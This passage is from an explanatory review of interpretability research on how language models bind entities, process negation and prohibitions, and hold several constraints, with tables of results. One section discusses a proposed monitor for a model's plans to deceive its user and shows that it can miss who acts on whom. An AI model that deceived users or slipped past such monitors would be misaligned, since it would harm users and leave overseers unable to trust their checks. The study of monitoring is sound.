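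The model needs the pointer because a token can draw only on earlier text. In "Tim loves tea", the model can copy information about Tim to "tea" but not the reverse. To answer "Who loves tea?", it has to find "tea" first and use what is stored there to point back to Tim. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) traces order and names to the queries and keys of individual attention heads, where a model would have to compare them.

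The refund instruction involves only two customers, so order would probably be enough for the model to match each one to the right remedy. A company policy that assigns different remedies to twenty kinds of customer is riskier. If the model makes a mistake in the middle of the list, it will probably give a customer the remedy from the entry above or below.

### When the instruction changes

Suppose the user adds, "Actually, swap them." The model could rewrite its record of who gets what as soon as it reads the correction, or keep the original record and apply the swap when it answers.

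*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested this with three boxes. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the prompt then swaps the contents of R and S before asking what is in Box R. In Gemma 2 9B, patching showed that the model retrieved "sock" directly from its mention in the first sentences, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction and the question. The model apparently left the original pairs in place and worked out at the end that it had to look up S to answer a question about R.

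Using only 38 of its 672 attention heads, the model answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 34 per cent when it used random sets of the same size. One group of these heads determined which tokens received attention. When the researchers changed the tag in these heads' queries, attention moved to the other box's tokens. Changing the tags in the keys as well cancelled the effect, much as exchanging both sets of tags did in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. The cancellation was much weaker in two Llama models, where the keys carried most of the binding information, so the details vary between model families.

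After the correction, a probe at the words "a fair refund" would therefore still show the refund tagged for the older customer, although the letter correctly offers it to the younger one.

### Why models learn to bind

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens instead of words and changed the pairings in each sequence, so the network could not learn that Bob is usually tall. The network developed tags, and swapping them reversed its answer every time. The same happened in a network without attention.

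How often exchanging the tags reversed the answers depended on the variety of the training data. It reversed just 23 per cent of answers when the vocabulary had only five tokens, and 44 per cent when each token always served as a name or always as a property during training. Ordinary text has intermediate variety, since people pair some words far more often than others. These networks are tiny, but the results suggest testing a model on unusual pairings, because a model that matches remedies to customers by how often they appeared together in training will get the usual pairings right anyway.

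### Who does what to whom

Binding also matters for monitoring a model's thoughts. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, but only the model's plan is an emergency. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposed monitor that reads the verbalizable workspace, a small part of the residual stream. Each direction in the workspace makes the model more likely to produce a particular word, so the monitor can display the active directions as a list of words.

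The researchers trained probes on Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models to tell which member of a pair, such as a doctor and a nurse, had acted on the other in a sentence. At the end of the sentence, probes on the whole residual stream were right in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. Probes on the workspace were right in only 57 to 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and did no better than probes on a random part of the stream of the same size.

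Despite the high scores, a probe trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students did worse than chance on drivers and passengers, even when given the whole residual stream. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the way they set up the probe, but the probes may have learned how the model represents "doctor" as the one who acts, rather than how it represents acting in general. Probes at the noun itself did transfer to new pairs, but with only 59 to 64 per cent accuracy.

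The workspace sometimes matters for binding. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, removing the workspace's ten most active directions at the noun reduced the model's accuracy on who did what from 99 to 74 per cent, while removing random directions did almost no harm. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to binding. A monitor of this kind might list "refund", "apology", "older" and "younger" for the letter and give no warning that the model had mixed them up.

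### Directions that read but do not steer

Even if a probe can detect "refund for the older customer", using the probe's direction to change who gets the refund can go badly wrong. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) show this kind of failure in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, which studies models that accept pictures as well as text. They looked for directions for 36 objects, each combining one of six colours with one of six shapes.

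They steered by replacement. To turn a red square into a blue triangle, they measured how far each activation pointed along the "red square" direction, removed that amount and added the same amount of "blue triangle". They counted a success only if the model reported a blue triangle, stopped reporting a red square and still described a third object correctly. They obtained the directions in three ways:

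| Source of the directions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probe, restricted to ten dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Averaged activations | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

Each average is the mean activation for one object minus the mean over all objects. The restricted probes keep only the ten dimensions in which the 36 probe directions differ most. Ten dimensions are needed if an object's representation is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, because separating six colours takes five dimensions and separating six shapes takes another five.

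Savietto and colleagues think the unrestricted probes learned shortcuts that separate the training examples without following the structure the model uses. A simple example shows how a perfect probe can point in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. A red square adds 1 to the first number. Brightness varies between pictures and adds the same amount to both numbers. The best way to detect a red square is to subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the brightness, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But a red square changes the activation by (1, 0). Pushing the activation along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which a red square leaves unchanged. Subtracting the average activation without a red square from the average with one gives the right direction, (1, 0), provided that the two groups of pictures are equally bright on average.

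Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a further reason, based on echo features. If an activation holds one copy of a concept for the current word and another for the previous word, a probe can read either copy, but the model's next word may depend mostly on the one the probe doesn't read.

A probe's direction may therefore detect a concept well but be useless for steering the model, so a failed attempt to steer with it is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. A researcher who saw only the top row of the table might have concluded that these models have no usable representation of a red square.

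However, averages did worse than restricted probes in InternVL, and they include anything that tends to accompany the concept, so they are not a safe default. The comparison was also uneven, because the probes learned from pictures of several objects and the averages came from pictures of a single object. It makes sense to try several directions and judge each by how it affects the output, including the parts that should stay the same.

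The same study links these directions to binding errors. The researchers showed the models up to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was among them. The models were less accurate when the target's direction was closer to that of the most similar other object. A model shown a purple star and a blue heart could report a purple heart that wasn't there, much as a model writing a letter might attach the younger customer's apology to the older one.

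### Descriptions inside descriptions

Suppose the user had asked for "what the customer's lawyer would accept" instead of a fair refund. The model would have to get from the customer to the lawyer, and from the lawyer to an acceptable offer, without confusing the customer's lawyer with the lawyer's customer. Wattenberg and Viégas show that a model could do this by multiplying by one matrix after another, because the order of multiplication normally affects the result. Whether language models build such nested structures is an open question.

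*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) gives better evidence on whether models work out the middle step of a two-step task, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's year of birth. The prompt contained ten worked examples that showed only the book and the year. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B got the combined question wrong in 20 to 100 per cent of the cases where it could answer each step separately.

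To see how the model succeeded in the other cases, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into vocabulary scores, as the model itself does after its last layer. They found two patterns. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the right year appeared without any sign of the director. Most examples clearly fit one pattern or the other, and accuracy differed only weakly between the two.

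Models took the direct route more often when a single fixed shift could turn their input vectors into their answer vectors. How well such a shift worked accounted for 65 per cent of the variation between tasks in how strongly the middle step appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models compute an answer in steps when they have not already learned to produce it directly, which resembles the difference between building a phrase and retrieving an idiom. Converting activations into words can miss information that a model stores in another form, but a second decoding method and an intervention gave similar results.

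These tasks concern facts from training, whereas the customer's lawyer may exist only in the prompt. A model could still go straight from "lawyer" to a cautious offer that lawyers generally accept. The letter might look sensible, but it would be the same for every lawyer. A researcher could check this with two prompts, one stating before the word "lawyer" that this lawyer insists on a full refund, and the other that she would settle for half. If the model computes the middle step, which is what this lawyer would accept, patching the activation at "lawyer" from one prompt into the other should change the offer.

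Larger models combined steps better, but the improvement slowed as size increased. Llama 3 1B failed on 72 per cent of the questions whose steps it could answer, while the 405B version failed on 39 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, failed on 18 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, although other differences between the two may have contributed. A model that first writes down what the lawyer wants doesn't have to handle a nested description in one pass, and the user can check that step before reading the letter.

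## How negation and prohibition are represented

The ban in the refund instruction has to name the lawsuit, so a detector for the topic would respond at "lawsuit" whether the user forbids the subject or asks for it. The word "not" a few tokens earlier distinguishes the two cases, and the model has to combine it with what follows. If the user had written "The lawsuit should stay out of the letter", the ban would come after "lawsuit", and the activation at that word could not reflect it.

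Models can break a prohibition by discussing it. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), one rule forbade using a certain letter. Claude 4.7 Opus broke the rule 146 times, 46 of them because it used the letter when restating the rule. GPT-5.4 Pro broke it 431 times, 397 of them while explaining that it could not do the task.

### Suppressing a concept or constructing its negation

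A model could process "not a gas" by *suppression*, raising the scores of all kinds of matter and then lowering those of gases. Or it could use *construction*, building a representation of "not a gas" that raises the scores of solids and liquids. Construction is less suited to "do not mention the lawsuit", because that instruction allows almost any other topic and so doesn't identify a small set of alternatives to raise.

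Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with the same prompt without "not". They describe four steps:

1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the end of the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell from the activation there, almost perfectly, whether the prompt contained "not".
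2. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, carries a representation of the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not a gas" it raised the score of "solid", and for "not in Asia" that of "America". Disabling attention in these layers sharply reduced accuracy.
3. The same attention output lowers the scores of words for the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excludes Europe.
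4. MLPs in later layers, roughly 17 to 25, raise the score of the final answer.

A model could carry out the first step by adding the same "not" vector to every negated phrase. It could not carry out the second step this way, because no single vector can be added to turn both "gas" into "solid" and "Asia" into "America".

Zhou and colleagues consider construction the main mechanism. They used a language model to label the results. It found words related to the negated phrase among the ten that attention promoted most for more than 80 per cent of prompts, but found words for the excluded concept among the most suppressed for only a little over 30 per cent. The comparison is probably biased towards construction, because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". The fourth step also has less support than the second, because it relies partly on 13 interpretable SAE items from eight prompts.

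These mechanisms often fail to determine the answer. Across six open models, the right answer scored higher than the wrong one for only 45 to 58 per cent of prompts with "not", compared with over 90 per cent without it. Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in later layers that follow simple associations, which leads a model to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Disabling attention at the last token from a certain layer onwards raised accuracy to between 64 and 69 per cent, although they chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results.

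### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a good answer to the second question. Among the questions that a model had first answered correctly, it often gave the same answer again:

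| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also chose certain replacements more often than others, which led to errors when one of those replacements was the answer they had to avoid.

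People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model may treat "not" as a mistake, and the rates may overstate its difficulty with negation. Strong models can do much better when the task is explicit. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gave models logic problems and specified how to interpret "not". Open models scored between 31 and 74 per cent, but two frontier models scored 100 per cent on the main set.

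Yoon and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 12B to find out how models produce a new answer when a prompt contains "not". Information about "not" first reached the words that specify the type of answer, "the capital of", and then the last token. At the last token, it shifted the activation in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting the average shift brought back the original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases. After this shift, some attention heads retrieved less information from "Spain", which weakened "Madrid", and others drew more on "the capital of", which supported cities in general. Finally, some units in the MLPs promoted one particular candidate, such as "Paris".

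On this account, the model weakens one answer and strengthens another, rather than using its knowledge of Madrid to work out what to exclude. It fails if the change is too small. In successful cases, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 per cent, but in failures it fell only from 38 to 17 per cent. But removing what the selected heads retrieved from those words changed only 5 per cent of the failed answers, while doubling the effect of "not" on the selected MLP units changed 41 per cent. Weak support for an alternative therefore seems to explain more of the failures than weak suppression does.

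The proposed remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), exaggerates the effect that "not" already has on the model's scores:

target score = score without "not" + β × (score with "not" − score without "not")

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 without "not", and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so Madrid still ranks first. Setting β = 2 doubles these changes, giving targets of 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris, which puts Paris ahead by 2. The method picks the smallest β that gives some alternative a large enough lead, and requires a larger lead when the model was more confident in its original answer. It then trains the model towards these targets while penalising changes to its answers to ordinary questions.

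After training on one set of questions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 97 per cent of the time on new questions of the same kind, up from 58 per cent. On five other sets, the rate rose from 47 to 85 per cent. The model's general ability hardly changed. Standard fine-tuning on example answers produced about the same rates, but the model learned to give the same few answers to almost everything.

### Where the two accounts differ

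Both papers find that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens alternatives, and that it affects the computation even when the model answers wrongly. But Zhou and colleagues find a representation of the negated phrase, while Yoon and colleagues find a general push towards answers the model already tends to give. The tasks could explain this difference. To name an animal that is not an amphibian, a model has to distinguish the animals the phrase excludes. But it can name a city that is not the capital of Spain by answering "Paris", without representing everything that is not the capital of Spain.

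The papers also disagree about why models fail. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to competing attention heads, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the weakness of the negation mechanism itself. The tasks do not settle the disagreement. A direct test would be to disable the late attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which both papers studied in some version, and check whether the model stops repeating "Madrid".

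### Present in the embedding but lost in the comparison

Comparing embeddings by similarity, a common way of reading them, can miss negation that a model represents. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into vectors so that a search engine can rank pictures by their similarity to a caption. The rankings for "a dog" and "no dog" would be almost the same, since the correlation between such pairs was 0.94. Given a caption of the form "no X", a picture without X scored higher than a picture with X only 11 per cent of the time.

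Yet the caption vectors did contain information about "no". Similarity scores can hide this information, as in a toy example where each vector has two numbers, one for dogs and one for their absence. Let "no dog" be (1, 0.2), a picture of a dog (1, 0) and a picture without one (0, 1). The caption's dot products with the pictures are 1 and 0.2, so it matches the picture of the dog better. If the caption's second number were ten times larger, the dot products would be 1 and 2, and the caption would match the correct picture better. Alshehri and colleagues similarly amplified the part of the caption vector that the words for objects did not explain, which raised accuracy from 12 to about 66 per cent. This did not work for "neither A nor B", where that part pointed in the wrong direction.

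CLIP does not write text, so its error rates are weak evidence about chatbots. But the same problem can arise in a study of activations. The vectors for "mention the lawsuit" and "do not mention the lawsuit" may be very similar even if a probe can distinguish them.

### What "not" covers

The *scope* of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. "Do not send a rude or late reply" normally forbids both rude replies and late ones:

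not (rude or late) = (not rude) and (not late)

A model told "do not send a rude or late reply" might treat a late reply as acceptable if it applied "not" only to "rude". It also has to infer that the user still wants a reply, because sending nothing would literally satisfy the ban. Finding information about "not" at the word "late" would not show whether the model applies the negation to "late", since a word can follow "not" and still be outside its scope, as "brief" is in "do not be rude and be brief".

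There is little evidence on how models represent the scope of negation. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J 6B and Qwen3 4B on sentences from reviews. They extracted vectors from prompts with ten worked examples and inserted them into prompts without examples, to see whether the vectors alone could make the models do the task. For finding the negation word, the best vectors recovered 80 to 90 per cent of the answers that the models got right with examples. For finding its scope, they recovered at most about half, which may be partly because the answers often ran to several tokens. With examples, Qwen3's accuracy on scope was 76 per cent when it copied out the words in the scope, but 33 per cent when it had to name the last one.

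The evidence is clearer for conditions. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen3 8B rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". With the number 8, the answer is "dog". They then patched in activations from a prompt with a small number and the animals swapped, where the answer is also "dog" but the condition is false. When they patched a middle layer, the model almost always switched to "cat", so that layer represented whether the condition held. In Gemma 3 4B, patching layer 23 or later left the answer as "dog", so those layers represented the answer itself. They found no general mechanism for choosing between outputs, because a direction that swapped "dog" and "cat" did not work for other pairs.

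No known study examines how activations represent exceptions. *LOGicalThought* (2025) includes contract clauses with "unless", but uses them to test reasoning. A researcher could adapt the patching design to the instruction "do not mention the lawsuit unless the customer asks about it" and check if a middle layer encodes whether the customer has asked.

### Negated facts and forbidden conduct

"The customer did not mention the lawsuit" and "do not mention the lawsuit" share most of their words. The first describes something that did not happen, which a model can use once to answer a question, while the second is an instruction that applies to every word of the letter it writes. A probe that detects one may miss the other. The experiments on amphibians and capitals do not test prohibitions, and neither does asking a model what other people should do. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability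 in LLM Ethical Stance*, found that models' views on moral dilemmas often shifted when "should" became "should not", but they note that this does not measure compliance with instructions.

Few studies have examined a model's internal activity while it follows a ban. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model broke the ban in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when it was 0.8 or more. The outcome depended on the last six of the model's 28 layers, where MLPs raised the forbidden word's probability and attention lowered it. When the model had obeyed, Rana replaced the late activations with those from a run without the ban, and the word's probability rose by up to 0.38. The model seems to suppress the forbidden word rather than construct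 a representation that excludes it, though the experiment covers only one model and one-word answers.

Banning a word can also make a model more likely to produce it. In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27 per cent of failures, but also in 13 per cent of successes. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rebound in most of nine open models. However, it mainly compares the prompt with the same prompt followed by a long stretch of filler text, which might make any recently mentioned word less likely, banned or not.

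On balance, naming what to avoid helps. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34 per cent of its descriptions when the prompt did not list them, and in 91 per cent when it did. When the model was instead steered away from SAE items for those words, without being given the list, it avoided them in only 56 per cent. Following a ban therefore seems to involve more than weakening the model's representation of the banned concept, although the steering used only one layer and one SAE item per word.

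A model told not to mention a lawsuit in a letter could break the ban at any point in the text. If each of 100 words carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk of mentioning the lawsuit, about one letter in ten would mention it. Compliance can also fall as a conversation gets longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of cases at the fifth turn but only 33 per cent at the sixteenth, while it always included a required reference number. Two of the other three models with comparable data showed the same pattern, but Gemma 4 31B did not. One possible reason for the pattern is that the required number appears in the model's earlier replies and so serves as a reminder, whereas leaving out bullet points adds nothing to the text that could do the same.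 Repeating the ban before compliance had dropped too far restored compliance.

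## How several constraints are held at once

The refund instruction contains two offers, a word limit, and a ban, and a letter can satisfy any one of these requirements while breaking the others. A model could form an internal summary of the requirements as soon as it has read them, or it could attend back to each one as it writes. A probe at a single token could detect such a summary but would miss information the model only retrieves later.

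### A digest at the full stop

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo 2, a family of open models, forms a summary of an instruction by the time it reaches the instruction's last token. They used the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by an adjective. They recorded the activation at the full stop that ended the instruction. Then they replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token, kept the adjective, and patched the recorded activation into the filler. If the activation contained a summary of the instruction, the patch should help the model find the antonym without reading the instruction.

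The patch helped, but only slightly. The researchers measured the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the answer is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. In the 1B models, the best patches to one or two layers raised this by at most 0.17. The model therefore does some of the computation before it sees the adjective, but the digest seems a poor substitute for the instruction.

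A linear probe on these activations could distinguish the instructions with over 98 per cent accuracy, even when the researchers reworded them. The layers' effects on the answer do not simply add up. When the 1B base model had to state whether an animal can fly, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17, while patching either layer alone raised it by at most about 0.05. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this effect superadditive and conclude that the layers interact non-linearly.

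Some of the effect may come from the measure. Moving the right answer from 20th to 10th place adds 0.05 to its reciprocal rank, but moving it from 10th to 5th adds 0.1, so the second of two similar improvements can look larger. The paper also reports changes in the answer's raw score, which avoid this problem and sometimes show the opposite pattern. In a task about metaphors, patching layer 0 of the same model raised the score by 5.49 and patching layer 1 raised it by 4.96, but no pair of layers did better than layer 0 alone. The paper's significance test does not resolve this, because it counts ties as superadditive. Still, the single-layer effects clearly don't add up to the joint effect, since their sum can be smaller or larger. This shows how patching one site at a time can miss part of an instruction or count the same part twice.

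The instruction about flying animals had a second sentence, "Print 'yes' or 'no'." The researchers followed the strongest attention links through the 1B models and counted the paths that favoured the right answer. More of these paths began at the first full stop than at the last. The model may therefore summarise an instruction piece by piece, in which case it could store one summary at each comma in the refund instruction. That is only a guess, because the study used short instructions that each set a single task.

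### The dictionary items behind an instruction

Even a simple instruction does not correspond to one item in an SAE's dictionary. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 800 texts with and without an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French", and picked the items that the instruction switched on most consistently. They used six wordings in four languages so the items would not depend on one phrasing. Then they added the items to the model's activation when the prompt contained no instruction, and checked whether the model still translated the text.

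Adding a single item did not help, even when that item responded to "translated", "French" and the names of other languages. Results improved with about ten items and were best with 15. At that number, roughly 70 per cent of outputs followed the instruction at least partly and 25 per cent followed it fully. Results got worse with more than 15.

The number of items depends on the dictionary, because SAEs often split one concept into several, so 15 items do not imply that the instruction has 15 parts. Steering worked best at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, where the model is about to choose its next word. One layer earlier, the share of outputs that at least partly followed the instruction dropped from 64 to 33 per cent, and at still earlier layers the method failed. One of the highest-ranked items at the last layer just promotes "French", "France" and "Paris", so the items may represent the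 French text that the model is about to write rather than the instruction itself.

He and colleagues also found that 14 per cent of outputs fully followed the instruction when it came before the text, compared with 23 per cent when it came after. A likely reason is that when the instruction comes first, the model has to process it without the text it applies to, whereas when it comes last, the model can combine the two straight away.

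### Looking back at the constraints

While it writes, a model can also return to the words of the instruction through attention. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured how much it does so. For each token the model writes, they calculated

constraint attention = (sum of the attention weights on the constraint tokens) ÷ (number of constraint tokens)

after averaging the weights over all the attention heads in a layer. If the three tokens of a constraint receive weights of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, its constraint attention is 0.03.

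The researchers used the measure to investigate why, surprisingly, models followed constraints less well when asked to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, compliance fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, fell only from 90.6 to 90.2. After reading the answers, the researchers concluded that reasoning helped with formats and unusual keywords, but also led models to focus on content and neglect simple limits, or to add explanations meant to be helpful that broke a rule. For example, a model that reasons at length about what would be fair to the older customer could easily write more than 100 words.

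Attention to the constraints was usually lower when the model reasoned before answering. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, it fell most, on average, in the cases where reasoning hurt performance. Part of the drop occurs because attention weights sum to one, so each reasoning token takes some attention that could have gone to the constraints. This does not easily explain why the drop was larger when reasoning hurt performance, since the length of the reasoning did not predict success.

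The measure counts only attention to the constraint's original words in the prompt, so a model that copied "under 100 words" into its reasoning and then attended to the copy would score low. The evidence is also correlational. A direct test would be to increase attention to the constraint tokens in failed cases and see whether the model then complies.

### Compliance as constraints accumulate

Agents are models that act through tools such as search engines and databases, and companies often give them far longer instructions than the refund example. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications, with an average of 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, met 59.8 per cent of the constraints, and no model followed more than 27.2 per cent of the instructions in full. Success generally fell as the number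 of constraints rose, and models fully followed almost none of the instructions longer than 6,000 words.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro still broke a ban on a single letter, so the difficulty has not disappeared.

The two figures for o1-mini show that failures tend to cluster. If the model had an independent 59.8 per cent chance of meeting each constraint, it would follow an instruction with 12 constraints in full only about 0.2 per cent of the time:

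0.598¹² ≈ 0.002

In fact it followed 26.9 per cent of the instructions in full. Some of the gap arises because instructions differ in length and the benchmark ignores conditional constraints that do not apply. But the gap is so large that the model probably handles some instructions well as a whole and others badly, rather than forgetting each constraint at random.

Conditional constraints were especially hard to meet. o1-mini met 59.8 per cent of the constraints stated plainly but only 37.5 per cent of those that applied under a condition. Qi and colleagues took conditional constraints that four of the models had failed and removed the condition, so that the constraint always applied. The model then complied in more than 30 per cent of cases, which suggests that it had misjudged whether the condition applied. In the others it still failed, so the condition was not the main obstacle. For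 example, a model told "do not mention the lawsuit unless the customer asks about it" might mention the lawsuit because it misjudged whether the customer had asked, or because it would also fail to follow "do not mention the lawsuit".

Qi and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generally do better, which seems to contradict the results on IFEval. But the differences are small. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, met 57.9 per cent of the constraints, compared with 56.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. On IFEval, V3 scored higher, with 85.2 per cent to R1's 83.3. Neither result is a strong reason to turn reasoning on or off for every instruction.

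### Adding one vector per constraint

Steering offers a causal test of how constraints combine. If each constraint has its own direction, adding their steering vectors should make the model follow all of them. The joint vector is

v_joint = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

where each *v* is the vector for one attribute, such as conciseness, and each α sets its strength.

Whether combining several vectors works depends partly on the angles between them. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these angles for five tones of voice at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so they point in partly opposite directions. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so they overlap.

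Suppose both vectors have length one and strength 1, and let *c* be their cosine. The dot product of their sum with either vector is then

push along each vector = 1 + c

When the vectors for "concise" and "expert" are added together, each cancels almost half of the other, so each tone gets only 0.55 times the intended push. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" reinforce each other, so each tone gets 1.46 times the intended push. Too strong a push tends to make the text incoherent.

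A researcher could compensate for the cancellation by raising both strengths to 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. But the joint vector would then be almost twice as long as a single tone's vector, which also risks incoherence. With three tones, each strength depends on two cosines, and changing one strength means readjusting the other two. Raw steering vectors also differ in length. In another set of traits, the longest was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest at one layer, so it would dominate a simple sum.

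Ghasemi and colleagues scored the results with a measure that is positive only when every targeted tone improves. For Llama 3.2 3B, adding vectors scored 2.52 with one tone, 0.44 with two and −0.13 with three. Their method, ORBIT, rotates the activation within the space spanned by all the vectors, towards the tones it currently points away from, and keeps its length the same. ORBIT scored 2.76 with one tone, 0.81 with two and 0.02 with three.

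ORBIT avoids much of the interference between separate vectors, yet it still scored close to zero with three tones, possibly because some tones conflict in the text itself. An expert answer usually contains more detail than a concise one, and no choice of vectors can remove that conflict. ORBIT did better on personality traits such as humour and empathy, scoring 0.99 with three traits, compared with 0.11 for adding the vectors.

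### Does adding vectors work?

Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, July 2026) tested steering vectors for writing styles such as rhyme, sarcasm and a formal tone in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The study combined vectors in several ways, including averaging them and adding each at a different layer. Using two vectors instead of one lowered the expression of each style by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100. With four vectors, most methods produced no sign of the styles.

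In September, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) defended adding vectors in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, arguing that earlier failures came from poor choices of layer and strength. In four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they found a suitable layer and strength for each attribute, then added each vector at its own layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the vector for the output language at layer 6 and the one for conciseness at layer 14. The vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so they should interfere little.

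Combining vectors worked better than prompting in only some cases. Adding a language vector to one that makes refusals less likely worked better, on average, than asking for both in the prompt. But developers train models to refuse certain requests however users word them, so prompting is a weak baseline there. When Kang and colleagues combined language and conciseness vectors, this generally worked less well than simply asking for a short answer in the language. They attribute this to a slight overlap between the two vectors in late layers. That explanation is not very convincing for Llama 3.1 8B, because they added both vectors in the first half of the network.

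The papers conflict most directly over steering at separate layers. When Subbiah and colleagues steered two styles this way, the coherence of the text fell to 41 out of 100 in Qwen and 48 in Llama, well below the 75 they required. However, they considered only layers 16 and 20 for each style, and they acknowledge that they could have tuned the steering strengths further. Their styles may also compete more than language and conciseness do, since a model can easily write briefly in German. The baselines differ too. Kang and colleagues compared combined steering with prompting, while Subbiah and colleagues compared it with steering one style at a time. Combined steering can therefore outperform prompting even if it produces each attribute more weakly than steering for that attribute alone.

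It would help to run both methods on the same pairs of attributes, chosen to cover a wide range of cosines. If interference between directions is the main problem, the loss should follow the formula 1 + *c*. If the loss is just as large for unrelated vectors, the cause must be something else, perhaps how later layers respond to a larger total push.

As with any steering result, reliably steering a model by adding vectors would not show that the model builds the same sum when it reads the refund instruction. Addition also suits general qualities of a text better than exact or relational demands. A vector for conciseness makes a letter shorter but does not contain the number 100, and a sum of vectors for the customers and remedies cannot record which customer gets the refund.

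### Conceptors and the meaning of "and"

A conceptor describes a concept by a region of activation space instead of a single direction. Herbert Jaeger introduced the idea in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks. To build one, a researcher collects activations from texts that express the concept and computes a matrix *R*, which records how strong the activations are in each direction. The conceptor is

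C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, and *a* is a number called the aperture. To steer with the conceptor, the researcher multiplies the model's activation by *C*. Along any of its main axes, *C* keeps the fraction

r ÷ (r + a⁻²)

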